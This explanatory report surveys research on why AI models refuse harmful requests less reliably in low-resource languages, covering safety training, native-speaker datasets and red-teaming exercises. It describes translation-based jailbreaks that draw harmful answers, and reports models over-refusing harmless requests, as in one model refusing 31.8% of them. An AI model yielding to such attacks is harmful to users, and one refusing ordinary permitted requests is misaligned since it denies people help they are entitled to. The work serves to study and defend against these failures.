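# Native-speaker safety data and stress-testing for AI models in low-resource languages

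## What the multilingual safety gap is and how safety training works

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write from huge amounts of text in many languages. Developers then train them, mostly in English, to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help building a weapon or stalking someone. A model can end up writing passable Bengali or Swahili but refusing harmful requests less reliably in those languages than in English. The multilingual safety gap is the difference between how safely a model answers requests in English and how safely it answers equivalent requests in another language.

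Researchers have mostly looked for the gap in low-resource languages, which have little digital text to train on, regardless of how many people speak them. One proposed remedy is to have native speakers write the safety training data and stress-test the models in their own languages. This is slow and expensive, and cheaper methods exist, so its value depends largely on what native speakers catch that those methods miss.

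### What makes a language low-resource

Bengali shows how misleading the term "low-resource" can be. Mustafa and Wu point out in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (2026) that researchers commonly class Bengali as low-resource even though it has about 230 million native speakers, close to 3% of the world's population. But it has little text online, accounting for less than 0.1% of websites in W3Techs' *Usage of Bengali as content language broken down by web panels* (2026), compared with 49.5% for English in the same firm's *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026).

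Some researchers set a numerical cut-off. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) classifies languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text for pre-training. (A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training should make it refuse.) Languages with a share above 1% are high-resource, those between 0.1% and 1% are medium-resource, and those below 0.1% are low-resource. These categories do not always match numbers of speakers. Dutch has perhaps a tenth as many speakers as Bengali but counts as high-resource, while Hindi is medium-resource and Bengali, Tamil, Urdu and Swahili are low-resource.

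A percentage is a convenient way to define "low-resource", but people also use the term in other ways. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), by Nigatu and colleagues, found definitions in language-technology papers based on political and financial history, human and digital resources, existing tools and linguistic knowledge, and how much say a community has over the technology built for its language. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) prefers "low-resourced" because the word describes a state that is caused by outside factors and can change, as it did for Hebrew. One way to change it is to pay people to write data in the language.

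Mustafa and Wu distinguish scarcity of data from scarcity of evaluation (nobody has built a safety test for the language) and institutional scarcity (few research groups or trained annotators exist to build one). A language can have one kind of scarcity without the others. Bengali is short of text but now has purpose-built benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), including BanglaGuard and BengaliMoralBench. Central Asian languages, the Indigenous languages of the Americas and the languages of much of sub-Saharan Africa hardly appear in safety evaluation. Of the 27 safety benchmarks in Mustafa and Wu's review, only 7 centre on low-resource languages. Nine of the review's 10 general-ability benchmarks do, but the reviewers included those ten as examples of method, so the contrast is weaker than it looks.

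The distinction affects the remedy. Bengali has plenty of people who could write prompts, and the difficulty is finding an institution to hire, train and pay them. A language with a few thousand speakers may have too few people who could write them.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model learns its languages in pre-training, by predicting the next word across a huge body of text. Pre-training doesn't teach it to refuse requests. It learns that later, in safety training, from a much smaller set of examples that developers choose. Deng and colleagues traced the multilingual safety gap to this later stage, which covers few of the languages a model learns in pre-training.

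Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simpler of the two common methods. Each example pairs a prompt with an answer the model should imitate, and training adjusts the model to give that answer a higher probability, word by word. For safety, the prompt is a harmful request and the answer is a refusal, preferably one with a reason. Developers also include ordinary questions with helpful answers, because a model trained only on refusals tends to refuse everything.

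Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, a better one (the "chosen" answer) and a worse one (the "rejected" answer). Training minimises this quantity:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( p(chosen) / p₀(chosen) ) − log( p(rejected) / p₀(rejected) ) ] )

p is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and p₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the model made before this training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model must stay to the frozen copy. At the start, p equals p₀, so the bracket is zero and the loss is about 0.69. The loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

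In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) built a DPO dataset of this kind for 12 European languages, with more than 4,000 pairs in each. Every item has a harmful question, a refusal as the chosen answer and a harmful reply as the rejected one, all written by models. A manual audit of 1,200 samples found that every chosen answer was a valid refusal. Models can evidently write refusals well enough, at least in European languages, but it is harder to make sure they write the right questions.

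Before DPO, the usual approach was to train a separate reward model to score answers, then use reinforcement learning to train the main model to produce answers that score highly. This is difficult in low-resource languages, where reward models pick the better of two answers only 49–50% of the time, no better than chance, according to *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, a 2026 position paper by Lucas and colleagues. DPO removes the reward model, but a person or an automated system still has to decide which answer in each pair is better.

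After a model's safety training, developers stress-test it, or "red-team" it, by deliberately trying to make it behave unsafely. The testers may be people or other models. The prompts that succeed become material for the next round of training, in what Haider and colleagues, cited by Krasnodębska and colleagues, call a "break-fix" cycle. If the testers work only in English, the cycle directly repairs only the faults that show up in English. Some of the repair may spread to other languages, because behaviour that a model learns in one language can appear in another that it never trained on. Researchers call this cross-lingual transfer. Many deployed systems also use a guard model, a separate classifier that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe, and it too has to work in the language being used.

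Prompts for training and testing in a new language can be translated, localised or native-authored. A translated prompt might put an English request for extremist propaganda into Hausa but keep the same extremist movement. A localised prompt replaces the movement with one from the region, a substitution that *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) makes automatically for dozens of languages. A native-authored prompt is written in Hausa from the start by a native speaker, who may think of a slur or an old grievance that no English writer would have included. People anywhere recognise a global harm, such as bomb-making, but they need knowledge of a particular culture or history to recognise a local harm.

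### Attack success rate and over-refusal

A model's attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that it answers harmfully, and its over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Suppose testers give a model 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones in Bengali. If it answers 12 of the harmful prompts harmfully and refuses 7 of the harmless ones, its attack success rate is 12% and its over-refusal rate is 7%. A model that refused every prompt would have an attack success rate of 0%, but it would be useless because its over-refusal rate would be 100%.

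Real models come closer to that second case than one might expect. Neuwinger and colleagues tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B in 60 languages and measured an attack success rate of only 0.4% on translated prompts, but the model also refused 31.8% of the harmless prompts. Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT had a higher attack success rate, 4.2%, but refused only 3.2% of the harmless prompts. Someone who saw only the attack figures would pick GPT-OSS, and it would then refuse ordinary questions from many of its users. The over-refusal figures may be somewhat too high, since native or fluent speakers who checked a sample agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels.

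A low attack success rate can also mean that the model did not understand the question. In Deng and colleagues' tests, Llama2-chat, an early open model from Meta, gave unsafe answers to 1.27% of harmful prompts in Bengali, but 40.63% of its answers were irrelevant or incoherent. Some later studies therefore also report a comprehension rate, the share of prompts the model understood, judging by its answers. Without it, an improvement in a model's Bengali can look like a decline in its safety, because the model may start giving harmful answers where it used to give gibberish.

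Besides causing over-refusal, safety training can make the answers a model does give less helpful. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared four safety-trained models with copies that lacked the refusal mechanism, using harmless questions that merely sound sensitive. Another model picked the more helpful answer of each pair. The safety-trained version generally lost more often in other languages than in English. On two of the three question sets, outright refusals explained little of this gap, and the safety-trained models' answers had fewer usable steps and covered less. The other languages were Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, none of which falls below Deng and colleagues' 0.1% threshold. The gap was generally larger in the languages with fewer resources, which suggests that Bengali or Hausa speakers might fare worse still, but the study did not test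 those languages.

### How researchers found the gap

In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach showed that the safety training of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was far less effective in low-resource languages than in English. Yong summarised the result in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2024).

The same year, Deng and colleagues studied what might happen to users who were not trying to trick the model. They had native speakers translate 315 harmful English prompts into nine languages, three from each resource level. They gave the prompts unchanged to ChatGPT and GPT-4, then used GPT-4 as a model judge (a model that grades answers) on English translations of the responses. In English, both models answered unsafely less than 1% of the time. ChatGPT's unsafe rate averaged 4.34% in the high-resource languages and 14.92% in the low-resource ones, while GPT-4's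 averaged 3.60% and 10.16%. These results are the source of the finding that later papers repeat most, that low-resource languages drew harmful content about three times as often as high-resource ones.

However, Bengali, at 28.25%, accounts for most of ChatGPT's low-resource average. Without it, that average would drop to about 8%, below the medium-resource average of 11.32%. ChatGPT did as well in Swahili as in Vietnamese, a high-resource language, at 7.94% each, and it did worse in Thai, a medium-resource language, than in Swahili or Javanese. GPT-4's results follow the resource levels more closely. With only three languages per level, "three times" is best read as a rough description of two models' results on one set of prompts.

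In *The Language Barrier* (2024), Shen and colleagues also reported that models gave more harmful answers in lower-resource languages, as well as more answers irrelevant to the question. They attributed the harmful answers mainly to the shortage of data in these languages, in both pre-training and safety training. If that is right, safety data alone may not make a model safe in a language with little pre-training data.

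Deng and colleagues also proposed a remedy that required almost no human work. Starting from a few seed examples, ChatGPT generated 50 English training pairs, 30% of them on harmful requests and the rest on ordinary ones. It then translated them into the nine other languages, and the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on the resulting 500 pairs. Its average unsafe rate across the nine languages fell from 10.19% to 3.95%. Training on harmful requests had a side effect, however. The model scored 46.67% on two multilingual tests of reasoning and common sense when trained without harmful-request pairs, but 35.28% when trained only on them. The researchers suspected that the generated answers to harmful requests caused the drop, since most of them only declined and gave a brief reason.

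These results are for models that are now three years old, and figures for current models come later. Safety research has changed more slowly than the models. Yong and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 safety publications in 2025 and found that the field still centred on English and that the language gap in the research was growing, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026). Krasnodębska and colleagues cite a separate 2025 count by Röttger and colleagues, which found that 113 of 144 safety datasets were in English only.

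### Three positions on closing the gap

The first position is that native speakers should write the data and run the tests. Mustafa and Wu lean this way, calling for native-authored data and locally grounded harm categories. The second is that models should generate the data and native speakers check it, since recruiting speakers for such sensitive work is, as Neuwinger and colleagues put it, "costly and slow". The third is that English safety training should be made to transfer to other languages, so that nobody has to write model answers in each one. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu and colleagues, 2026) and *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) both pursue this aim.

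## The case for safety data written by native speakers

What counts as harmful differs from place to place. People who write safety prompts in English write about the harms they know, and translating those prompts does not change their subjects. Translated data will therefore lack prompts about some local harms, and only people who know the language and the culture can add them.

Harms differ by place. *IndoSafety* (Azmi, Al Kautsar et al., 2025) lists harms for testing chatbots in Indonesian. It keeps five broad risk areas from an English-language dataset and adds a sixth for harms specific to Indonesia, including one-sided accounts of disputed history, support for regional separatism, and misuse of Pancasila, the state philosophy, to justify discrimination or violence. A list written for English speakers would probably leave out the misuse of Pancasila.

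The same researchers translated two English datasets with Google's translation service and checked a sample of 100 Indonesian prompts. Prompts from one dataset read badly, and those from the other often seemed out of place because they still mentioned foreign people and institutions. A native speaker repaired them by hand, replacing American names with Indonesian ones, pounds with kilograms, and social security numbers with Indonesia's national identity number. Edits like these make a prompt sound local, but the idea behind it still comes from the English dataset.

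The claim that only native speakers can supply what is missing is more doubtful. *CultureGuard* (2025) adapts English prompts to other cultures before machine-translating them. Neuwinger and colleagues fill their templates from model-written notes on each culture's groups, events and institutions. Models can evidently produce some local content, so the case for native speakers depends on how much they get wrong or leave out.

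Local content may also matter less than the argument assumes. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared how models internally represent literal translations and localised prompts. Within a language, the two representations were similar, and both were only weakly linked to the patterns associated with safety in English. The evidence is correlational, but if it holds up, much of the problem lies in the language itself, and ordinary translated data might fix a good part of it.

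### The "Dual Curse"

*Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* adds an argument about fairness. Lucas and colleagues say that speakers of low-resource languages face two problems. Models give them harmful answers that English speakers would not get (the "Harmfulness Curse") and are also less useful to them, partly because they refuse reasonable requests (the "Relevance Curse"). The paper attributes these refusals to safety rules built around English-speaking norms. In a Muslim-majority country, for instance, a model may mistake a question about religious practice for extremism. If that is right, native speakers are needed to identify harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

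The evidence for the first curse is good. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same harmful prompts in 18 languages. Of the prompts it understood, GPT-4 answered at most 2% harmfully in any high-resource language, but between 25% (Halh Mongolian) and 38% (Igbo) in the low-resource ones. Lucas and colleagues quote a low-resource figure of 35% from the summary of *The Language Barrier*, but the paper's results for individual low-resource languages average 30%.

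The evidence for the second curse is much weaker. *The Language Barrier*, a 2024 paper by Shen and colleagues, found that GPT-4 understood fewer prompts in low-resource languages, with comprehension rates from 65% in Kamba to 82% in Armenian. But misunderstanding a request is different from refusing it, and all the test prompts were harmful, so the results cannot show how often the model refused harmless ones. Lucas and colleagues open with an example in which GPT-5 refuses to discuss Indonesia's mass killings of 1965–66 with a student writing in Javanese but answers the same question in English. They credit the example to *The Language Barrier*, but that paper tested GPT-4, and its main text describes no such case.

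Studies that measured refusals of harmless requests have mixed results. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three open models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages but only 43.9% in low-resource ones. They refused just 9.8% of harmless prompts in low-resource languages, so they were too permissive there and showed little sign of excessive caution. However, the harmless prompts were general, while the Dual Curse argument is mainly about questions on local religion, history and identity.

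*The Alignment Veto* (2025) comes closer to addressing such questions, but it studies Arabic, Persian and Turkish, which have more digital text. Switching from English to the local language made models refuse less often when the question gave them a persona and more often when it cast them as an observer. The models therefore seem to both underestimate and overestimate risk in these languages. Yoon and colleagues found less helpful answers outside English, which could also count as a second curse, though most of these answers were not refusals.

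### How native speakers wrote the Aya Red-teaming dataset

For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024), Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues at the research arm of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, built the Aya Red-teaming dataset. They paid native speakers of English, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Serbian and Filipino to write harmful prompts for it.

Each writer worked from a list of nine kinds of harm, such as hate speech, harassment and self-harm. The writer chose a language and dialect, wrote a prompt without borrowing from outside texts, and translated it into English without using Google Translate. The writer then recorded which kinds of harm the prompt involved and whether the harm was global or local.

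The guidelines warn that many submissions got this last judgement wrong. Under them, a question about how to consume marijuana counts as local because many countries allow it. So does a prompt containing a pet name for a baby that is affectionate in some languages but very offensive in Persian.

The writers produced 7,419 prompts, roughly 900 per language, and labelled 34% of them local. The other two-thirds or so concerned harms that an English-speaking writer could also have thought of. The local share was 19% in Arabic and 49% in Filipino. English, at 42%, had a higher share than Hindi or Russian. English speakers have local harms too, and translating English prompts carries those harms into other languages.

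### Training on the Aya prompts

The researchers then took 100 prompts in each language, half global and half local, as seeds for training data. Command R+, a Cohere model, rephrased the seeds and wrote variations on them, expanding about 600 prompts by native speakers into a safety set of 5,457 examples. Command R+ and a second Cohere model each answered the prompts, and GPT-4 chose the better answer, producing the chosen and rejected pairs that DPO needs. The researchers added general-purpose data until safety examples made up 15% of the total, then trained an older version of Aya 23 8B, Cohere's open multilingual model, on the mixture.

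Before this training, the model gave harmful answers to 31.3% of the test prompts, which were the dataset's harmful English prompts and machine translations of them. DPO after SFT cut that rate by 54.7%, to 14.2%, while SFT alone cut it by 56.6%, to 13.6%. Adding DPO did improve general usefulness. On ordinary questions judged by GPT-4, the DPO model won 71% of comparisons with the original model, against 67% for the SFT model. However, the DPO model's score for translating out of English dropped from 32.3 to 25.7. GPT-4 also graded the safety tests. Native speakers who rated a sample found about twice as much harm as GPT-4 did, although they also saw a large fall after training.

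The researchers next trained separate models on local harms, global harms, and both, then tested them on the prompts written by native speakers. The table shows how much harmful answers decreased compared with the original model.

| Safety prompts used in training | Local harms, DPO after SFT | Global harms, DPO after SFT | Local harms, SFT only | Global harms, SFT only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local only | 71.1% | 77.8% | 58.6% | 69.5% |
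| Global only | 59.3% | 66.2% | 56.7% | 64.8% |
| Both | 59.7% | 64.3% | 60.1% | 65.1% |

With DPO, training on local harms alone reduced global harms by 77.8%, while training on global harms alone reduced them by 66.2%. This surprised Aakanksha and colleagues. If the result held generally, it would strengthen the case for native-authored data, because prompts about local harms would be worth collecting even to reduce global ones.

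The advantage is much smaller with SFT alone, however. With DPO, training on both local and global harms did no better than training on global harms alone, which is odd if the local examples taught the model something extra. The researchers give no margins of error for these comparisons, so some of the differences may be noise.

A bigger limitation is that the experiment never compared prompts written by native speakers with translated ones. The local and global prompts both started from seeds written by native speakers, so the table compares prompts by subject, not by author. A model also wrote most of the training prompts, so the results support having native speakers write a few hundred seeds and a model generate more from them at least as well as they support having people write everything.

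The researchers also did not train or test in any strictly low-resource language. They used English, French, Spanish, Russian, Hindi and Arabic. By the Common Crawl thresholds that Deng and colleagues used, the first four are high-resource and the other two are medium-resource. The researchers dropped Serbian and Filipino at this stage because the base model did not support them, although Filipino had the largest share of local harms in the dataset.

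The benefits were uneven even within these six languages. On native-authored prompts, DPO after SFT cut harmful answers by 79.0% in Arabic and 72.4% in Hindi but by only 32.1% in French, where local harms increased. The researchers could not explain why, and took it as a sign that each language needs its own data.

### Two later collections

IndoSafety covers formal and colloquial Indonesian, as well as three regional languages with fewer speakers, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. The researchers wrote only 321 of its 2,514 prompts from scratch, all about Indonesian harms, although the dataset is often cited as native, human-checked data. An open model, QwQ-32B, expanded these to 1,042 prompts, which people then checked. The other 1,472 are localised translations of English prompts.

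The researchers then picked 500 of the Indonesian prompts for a test set. They used Google Translate to translate the prompts into the three regional languages and GPT-4o to rewrite them in colloquial Indonesian, and native speakers corrected the results. The Javanese prompts therefore came from Indonesian ones, many of which were originally in English. A harm that only Javanese speakers would recognise could still be missing from the test set.

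The tests showed that a model built for a region is not necessarily safe there. SahabatAI, a model made for Indonesia, gave unsafe answers to 13.6% of the prompts in formal Indonesian, 26.6% in Javanese and 34.8% in Sundanese. Sailor2, a model for South-East Asian languages, did worst of the ten models tested.

Azmi and colleagues trained Sailor2 on the other 2,014 prompts, paired with safe answers written by GPT-4o. All this training data was in formal Indonesian. Unsafe answers fell from 201 to 35 out of 500 in formal Indonesian, from 196 to 45 in Javanese and from 178 to 45 in Sundanese. On the prompts about specifically Indonesian harms, unsafe answers fell from 60 to 15 in Javanese and from 54 to 15 in Sundanese. Scores on six tests of general ability in Indonesian barely changed.

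This is the best result so far for locally grounded data in low-resource languages, but it also reflects cross-lingual transfer, because nobody wrote any Javanese or Sundanese training data. The researchers did not train a second model on the translated prompts alone, so it is unclear whether the handwritten prompts made the difference. They also did not test for over-refusal, so some of the gain could come from the model refusing harmless requests.

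The Amplify Initiative relied much more on human writers. *Amplify Initiative* (Rashid, Nakatumba-Nabende and colleagues, 2025) describes a project by Google Research and Uganda's Makerere University to collect prompts from doctors, teachers, lawyers, bankers, religious leaders and other professionals in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria and Uganda. The writers took a course on the risks of language models, then wrote prompts in an Android app that flagged near-duplicates. They labelled each prompt by topic, type of risk and the social group it concerned. Team members who knew the region checked the results.

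The 155 writers produced 8,091 adversarial queries, meaning prompts likely to draw an unsafe answer. Many concern topics an outsider would struggle to think of, such as widow inheritance in Malawi, the reputation of khat users in Kenya, or Nigeria's 1914 Marriage Ordinance. Health misinformation is a common theme. The project offers the queries for evaluating models, but leaves that and further uses, such as generating synthetic data from them, to later work. It has not yet shown whether training a model on the queries makes it safer.

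More than 60% of the queries are in English, and the rest are in Luganda, Swahili, Chichewa, Igbo, Akan and Nigerian Pidgin. Local knowledge is therefore partly separate from the local language. A Ghanaian nurse can describe a dangerous local belief about medicine in English, and someone else can translate it. That would still require a Ghanaian nurse, but it would weaken the case for requiring every prompt to be written first in Akan.

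Native authors have blind spots too. During the first phase in Uganda, some participants worried about what might happen to them if they wrote prompts about sexual orientation. Rashid and colleagues note that people in this position may avoid challenging social norms or authority. Writers from one country may also disagree about what is harmful, so hiring native speakers does not settle which of them should define the harms. Under the IndoSafety guidelines, for example, a model should refuse to argue for regional separatism, and some Papuans would object to that rule.

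### The pretraining objection

The main objection is that safety data in a low-resource language may do little good, whoever writes it. Shen and colleagues translated an English dataset of preferred and rejected answers into several high-resource and low-resource languages. They then trained Llama-2-7B, a model without safety training, on all the languages together.

Before safety training, the model gave harmful answers at nearly the same rate in high-resource languages (77.4%) and low-resource ones (80.4%), excluding prompts it did not understand. Supervised fine-tuning lowered these rates to 57.4% and 70.6%, while reinforcement learning with a reward model lowered them only to 66.0% and 78.0%. Using training data in just one low-resource language brought no benefit, even in that language. The researchers concluded that safety training worked poorly in these languages because the pre-training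 data contained too little text in them.

But all the training data in this experiment was translated by a fairly small machine-translation model. Bad Hausa or Kamba in the training examples might explain part of the failure, and native authors would avoid that problem. The direct test of the pretraining explanation was also weak. Shen and colleagues repeated the SFT on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra pretraining on multilingual text. Its rate of harmful answers was 2.4 percentage points lower in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap between them did not shrink.

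Lucas and colleagues take the objection further and call safety training after pre-training "structurally ineffective" in low-resource languages. They want developers to build safety in during pre-training, and cite a method that reduced harm by 78–89%. But Üstün and colleagues, who developed the original Aya model, got that reduction by fine-tuning it on synthetic refusals after pre-training, so the result, if anything, counts against the claim.

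Their own experiment is also hard to reconcile with it. They tested 20 guard models on 50 dialects of English and found average accuracy of 82.8% for standard American English and 67.1% for the dialects. Fine-tuning on dialect data reduced the overall difference to 0.2 points or less, although the models still missed more harmful content in six of the dialects. Lucas and colleagues stress that remaining difference, but it seems more important that training data in the right variety removed nearly all of the gap. However, English dialects are much closer to a model's pre-training text than Hausa is.

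The IndoSafety results suggest a milder version of the objection, that safety data may need a model that already has a reasonable grasp of the language or a close relative. Safety training worked well in Javanese and Sundanese, but the model, Sailor2, was built for South-East Asian languages. The researchers left out Minangkabau because Sailor2 does not support it. Neuwinger and colleagues also report large safety gains from generated data, including in languages absent from the training set.

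Aziz and colleagues looked inside the models for an explanation. A model converts each prompt into long lists of numbers. The researchers compared these numbers for harmful and harmless prompts in ten high-resource languages and found a pattern that marks a prompt as harmful. When they removed this pattern, the models refused far fewer harmful requests, so it evidently helps to cause refusals.

The researchers then looked for the same pattern in Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. In most cases the pattern still separated harmful from harmless prompts well, even where the models usually answered the harmful ones. But it was weaker, and often too weak to trigger a refusal. In many cases the researchers could restore refusals by strengthening it.

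This suggests that the models had learned enough of these languages in pre-training to recognise many harmful requests, but failed to act on that recognition. To correct this, the researchers needed only 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. They used them to build a filter that strengthened the signal for prompts it classed as harmful and removed it for the others. The filter widened the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts from about 34 percentage points to 54.5. The signal was still faint or muddled in some cases, and the pretraining objection may well be right about those.

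Even a small community could produce the few dozen native-authored prompts needed for its language. But the method reuses a concept of harm learned from high-resource languages, so it may not help with a local harm that the model has never learned to classify as harmful.

### Native and translated data compared

In principle, researchers could easily test whether native authorship matters by training one copy of a model on native-authored safety data and another on the same amount of translated data, then comparing them on prompts that neither had seen. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment for safety training. One difficulty is that native prompts also differ from English ones in meaning, context and length, so it is hard to tell what caused any difference in the results. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026), which studies the parts of a model involved in refusals, gives this as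 its reason for using strict translations.

Work on guard models offers some indirect evidence. Lemofouet and colleagues report that the developers of LionGuard 2, a content filter for Singapore, found that naively translated training data made it perform worse. They also report that in non-English tests, CultureGuard beat models trained on translated English data. CultureGuard's own data went through machine translation, so its advantage is better evidence for local content than for native authors. The same review cites a study in which translating a text into English and then classifying it worked better than using multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages.

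The closest matched experiment concerns general instructions. In *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned eight models in Spanish, Russian and Chinese. For each language, they compared training on questions and answers written by native speakers with training on an equal number translated from English. They used nearly 4,000 examples each for Spanish and Chinese and 423 for Russian.

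The models trained on native data usually did better on tests written by native speakers. They also did better on a translated reading test that required finding the answer in a passage. On translated tests of mathematics and general knowledge, the source of the training data made no clear difference. On open-ended questions, the result depended on which model graded the answers. A researcher who used only translated tests could easily conclude that native data wasn't worth the cost.

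To find out why native data helped, Chen and colleagues also translated the native examples into another language and back, which added translation errors but kept the original subjects. Models trained on this data still did better than models trained on data translated once from English. So the lack of local knowledge in the English-derived data seems to have hurt more than translation errors did, which fits the argument for native authors.

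How far this applies to safety training in Hausa or Sundanese is uncertain. The researchers chose languages with good machine translation, and native data might have a larger advantage where translation is poor. But on tasks where the models had to write out an answer, the advantage was greatest for the strongest models. Models are generally weaker in low-resource languages, so the advantage there might be smaller.

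## The case for stress-testing by people who speak the language

Native speakers can also test a trained model. A tester types a request, reads the answer and decides what to try next. Someone who knows the language and the place may notice harm that a foreign developer would miss. But testing doesn't fix the model, so its value depends on what the developer does about the failures it finds.

### How an exercise runs

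Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, ran a stress-testing exercise in late 2024 with the non-profit Humane Intelligence. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology came from nine Asian countries to test models in person, and 308 people from seven countries took part online. The models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, Cohere's Aya 23 8B and SEA-LION, which AI Singapore built for South-East Asian languages.

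The organisers first had to choose which harms to look for. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 22 people who build or use stress-testing datasets, argues that such choices largely decide which harms a test can reveal. IMDA limited its exercise to stereotypes. At two online workshops, the experts gave examples from their own countries and voted on the kinds of bias that worried them most. The Indian experts put caste first, which has no category in the American question set that IMDA used as a starting point. The Vietnamese experts pointed out that age prejudice in Vietnam tends to be against the young.

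Most of the in-person testers knew a lot about language and culture but little about AI, so the organisers trained them and asked them to behave like ordinary users, not hackers. The testing platform hid the models' names. When testers thought an answer was biased, they flagged it and gave a reason. They earned more points for getting a biased answer in fewer messages, and bonus points for covering several kinds of bias and for original prompts.

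Trained annotators then accepted or rejected each flagged answer. They accepted 1,335 of 2,209 from the in-person round and 1,887 of 3,104 from the online round, or about 60% each time. IMDA found this the hardest part of the project, because finding annotators who knew each culture, training them and checking their decisions took a lot of work. Some cases were debatable. For example, when a man from the Indian state of Bihar was looking for a partner, a model suggested cities in Bihar. A tester flagged the answer as too narrow, but many Indians look for a partner from their own region.

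In the in-person round, annotators accepted 67.2% of the flagged answers in regional languages and 49.2% of those in English. IMDA treats this as a sign that safeguards against bias are weaker outside English, but warns that other factors may have influenced the result. One such factor is that IMDA-affiliated staff graded the English answers, while an annotator from each country graded the others. The percentages also exclude answers that testers did not flag, so they do not show how often the models failed.

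### What testers can find that a fixed list cannot

A fixed list of prompts is better for comparing models. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (Hu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) gave six models the same hateful remarks in five languages used in Singapore and had GPT-4o mini grade the replies. In Tamil, 14.64% of the replies from SeaLLM, a model for South-East Asian languages, were hateful, compared with 0.37% of those from GPT-4o mini itself. Testers in the Singapore exercise gave each model different prompts, so its results can't be used to compare models this way.

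But a fixed list can only cover harms its writers thought of. In Singapore, one tester asked for a conversation between three prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name, which the tester recognised as local racial stereotypes. The request looks harmless and the answer contains no insults, so someone unfamiliar with Singapore could easily have approved it. In another case, a model agreed with a false and insulting explanation of a Thai idiom about older women, and a grader who didn't know the idiom would have had no reason to object.

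Live testers can also ask follow-up questions, but this made little difference in Singapore, where 86.1% of the accepted failures took only one message. The scoring system rewarded short attempts, however, so longer conversations might have revealed more.

*Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) found many more harms that standard lists leave out, this time in text-to-image models. The researchers worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two Indian states, where students learned about AI safety in workshops and then looked for harmful images made by the models. The researchers encouraged them to use local symbols and whatever languages they normally spoke. Lecturers checked the submissions, and the research team reviewed them every week. The 524 participants submitted 26,139 failures, including 6,565 from Ghana and 5,152 from Nigeria.

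Some participants in Nigeria objected to a picture of a cat's eye because people there associate cats with witchcraft. Participants in Ghana flagged a picture of Ga fishermen fishing on a Tuesday, which is taboo, and one of a man waving with his left hand, which is rude. When a participant there asked for a surgeon from the Ewe people, the model drew a white man operating on a sheep, apparently because "ewe" is also the English word for a female sheep.

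It is debatable how many of these are safety failures. The picture of the surgeon is insulting, but a picture of people fishing on a Tuesday would bother very few people outside Ghana, and a model that refused to draw it would be less useful. Many other complaints were about inaccuracy, such as local dishes that looked like Western fast food. Rastogi and colleagues leave open how a model should respond when a request breaks a local norm. They also have much less evidence from Nigeria on problems outside the standard categories. Only 0.3% of the Nigerian submissions included a written comment about such a problem, compared with 21% of the Ghanaian ones, so they left Nigeria out of that part of the analysis.

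The researchers also compared their results with an earlier online exercise open to anyone. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024) reports that more than 70% of its first-round participants came from North America and Europe and none from Africa. The organisers lacked trained raters in many places, which made local harms hard to confirm. Only 83 prompts appeared in both collections. The online participants referred to specific cultures more often, in 74% of their prompts compared with 58% of the students'. But many of their references were to art, while the students wrote more about food, places, rituals and social life. Local recruitment therefore seems to have added more variety than cultural content.

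The students were still a narrow group, since they were probably younger, better educated and more familiar with Western media than most people in their regions. The work could also be upsetting. In Punjab, where the project paid for a counsellor, about 39% of the students used the service.

### The African Trust and Safety LLM Challenge

The African Trust and Safety LLM Challenge tested language models on a larger scale. The GSMA, which represents mobile operators, and Zindi, a platform for data-science competitions, announced it in March 2026. iAfrica reported that they wanted to build a reusable safety benchmark for African languages, which most existing tests neglect. Between 20 March and 19 April, participants submitted prompts that had made a model misbehave, along with the model's answer and an English version of the prompt.

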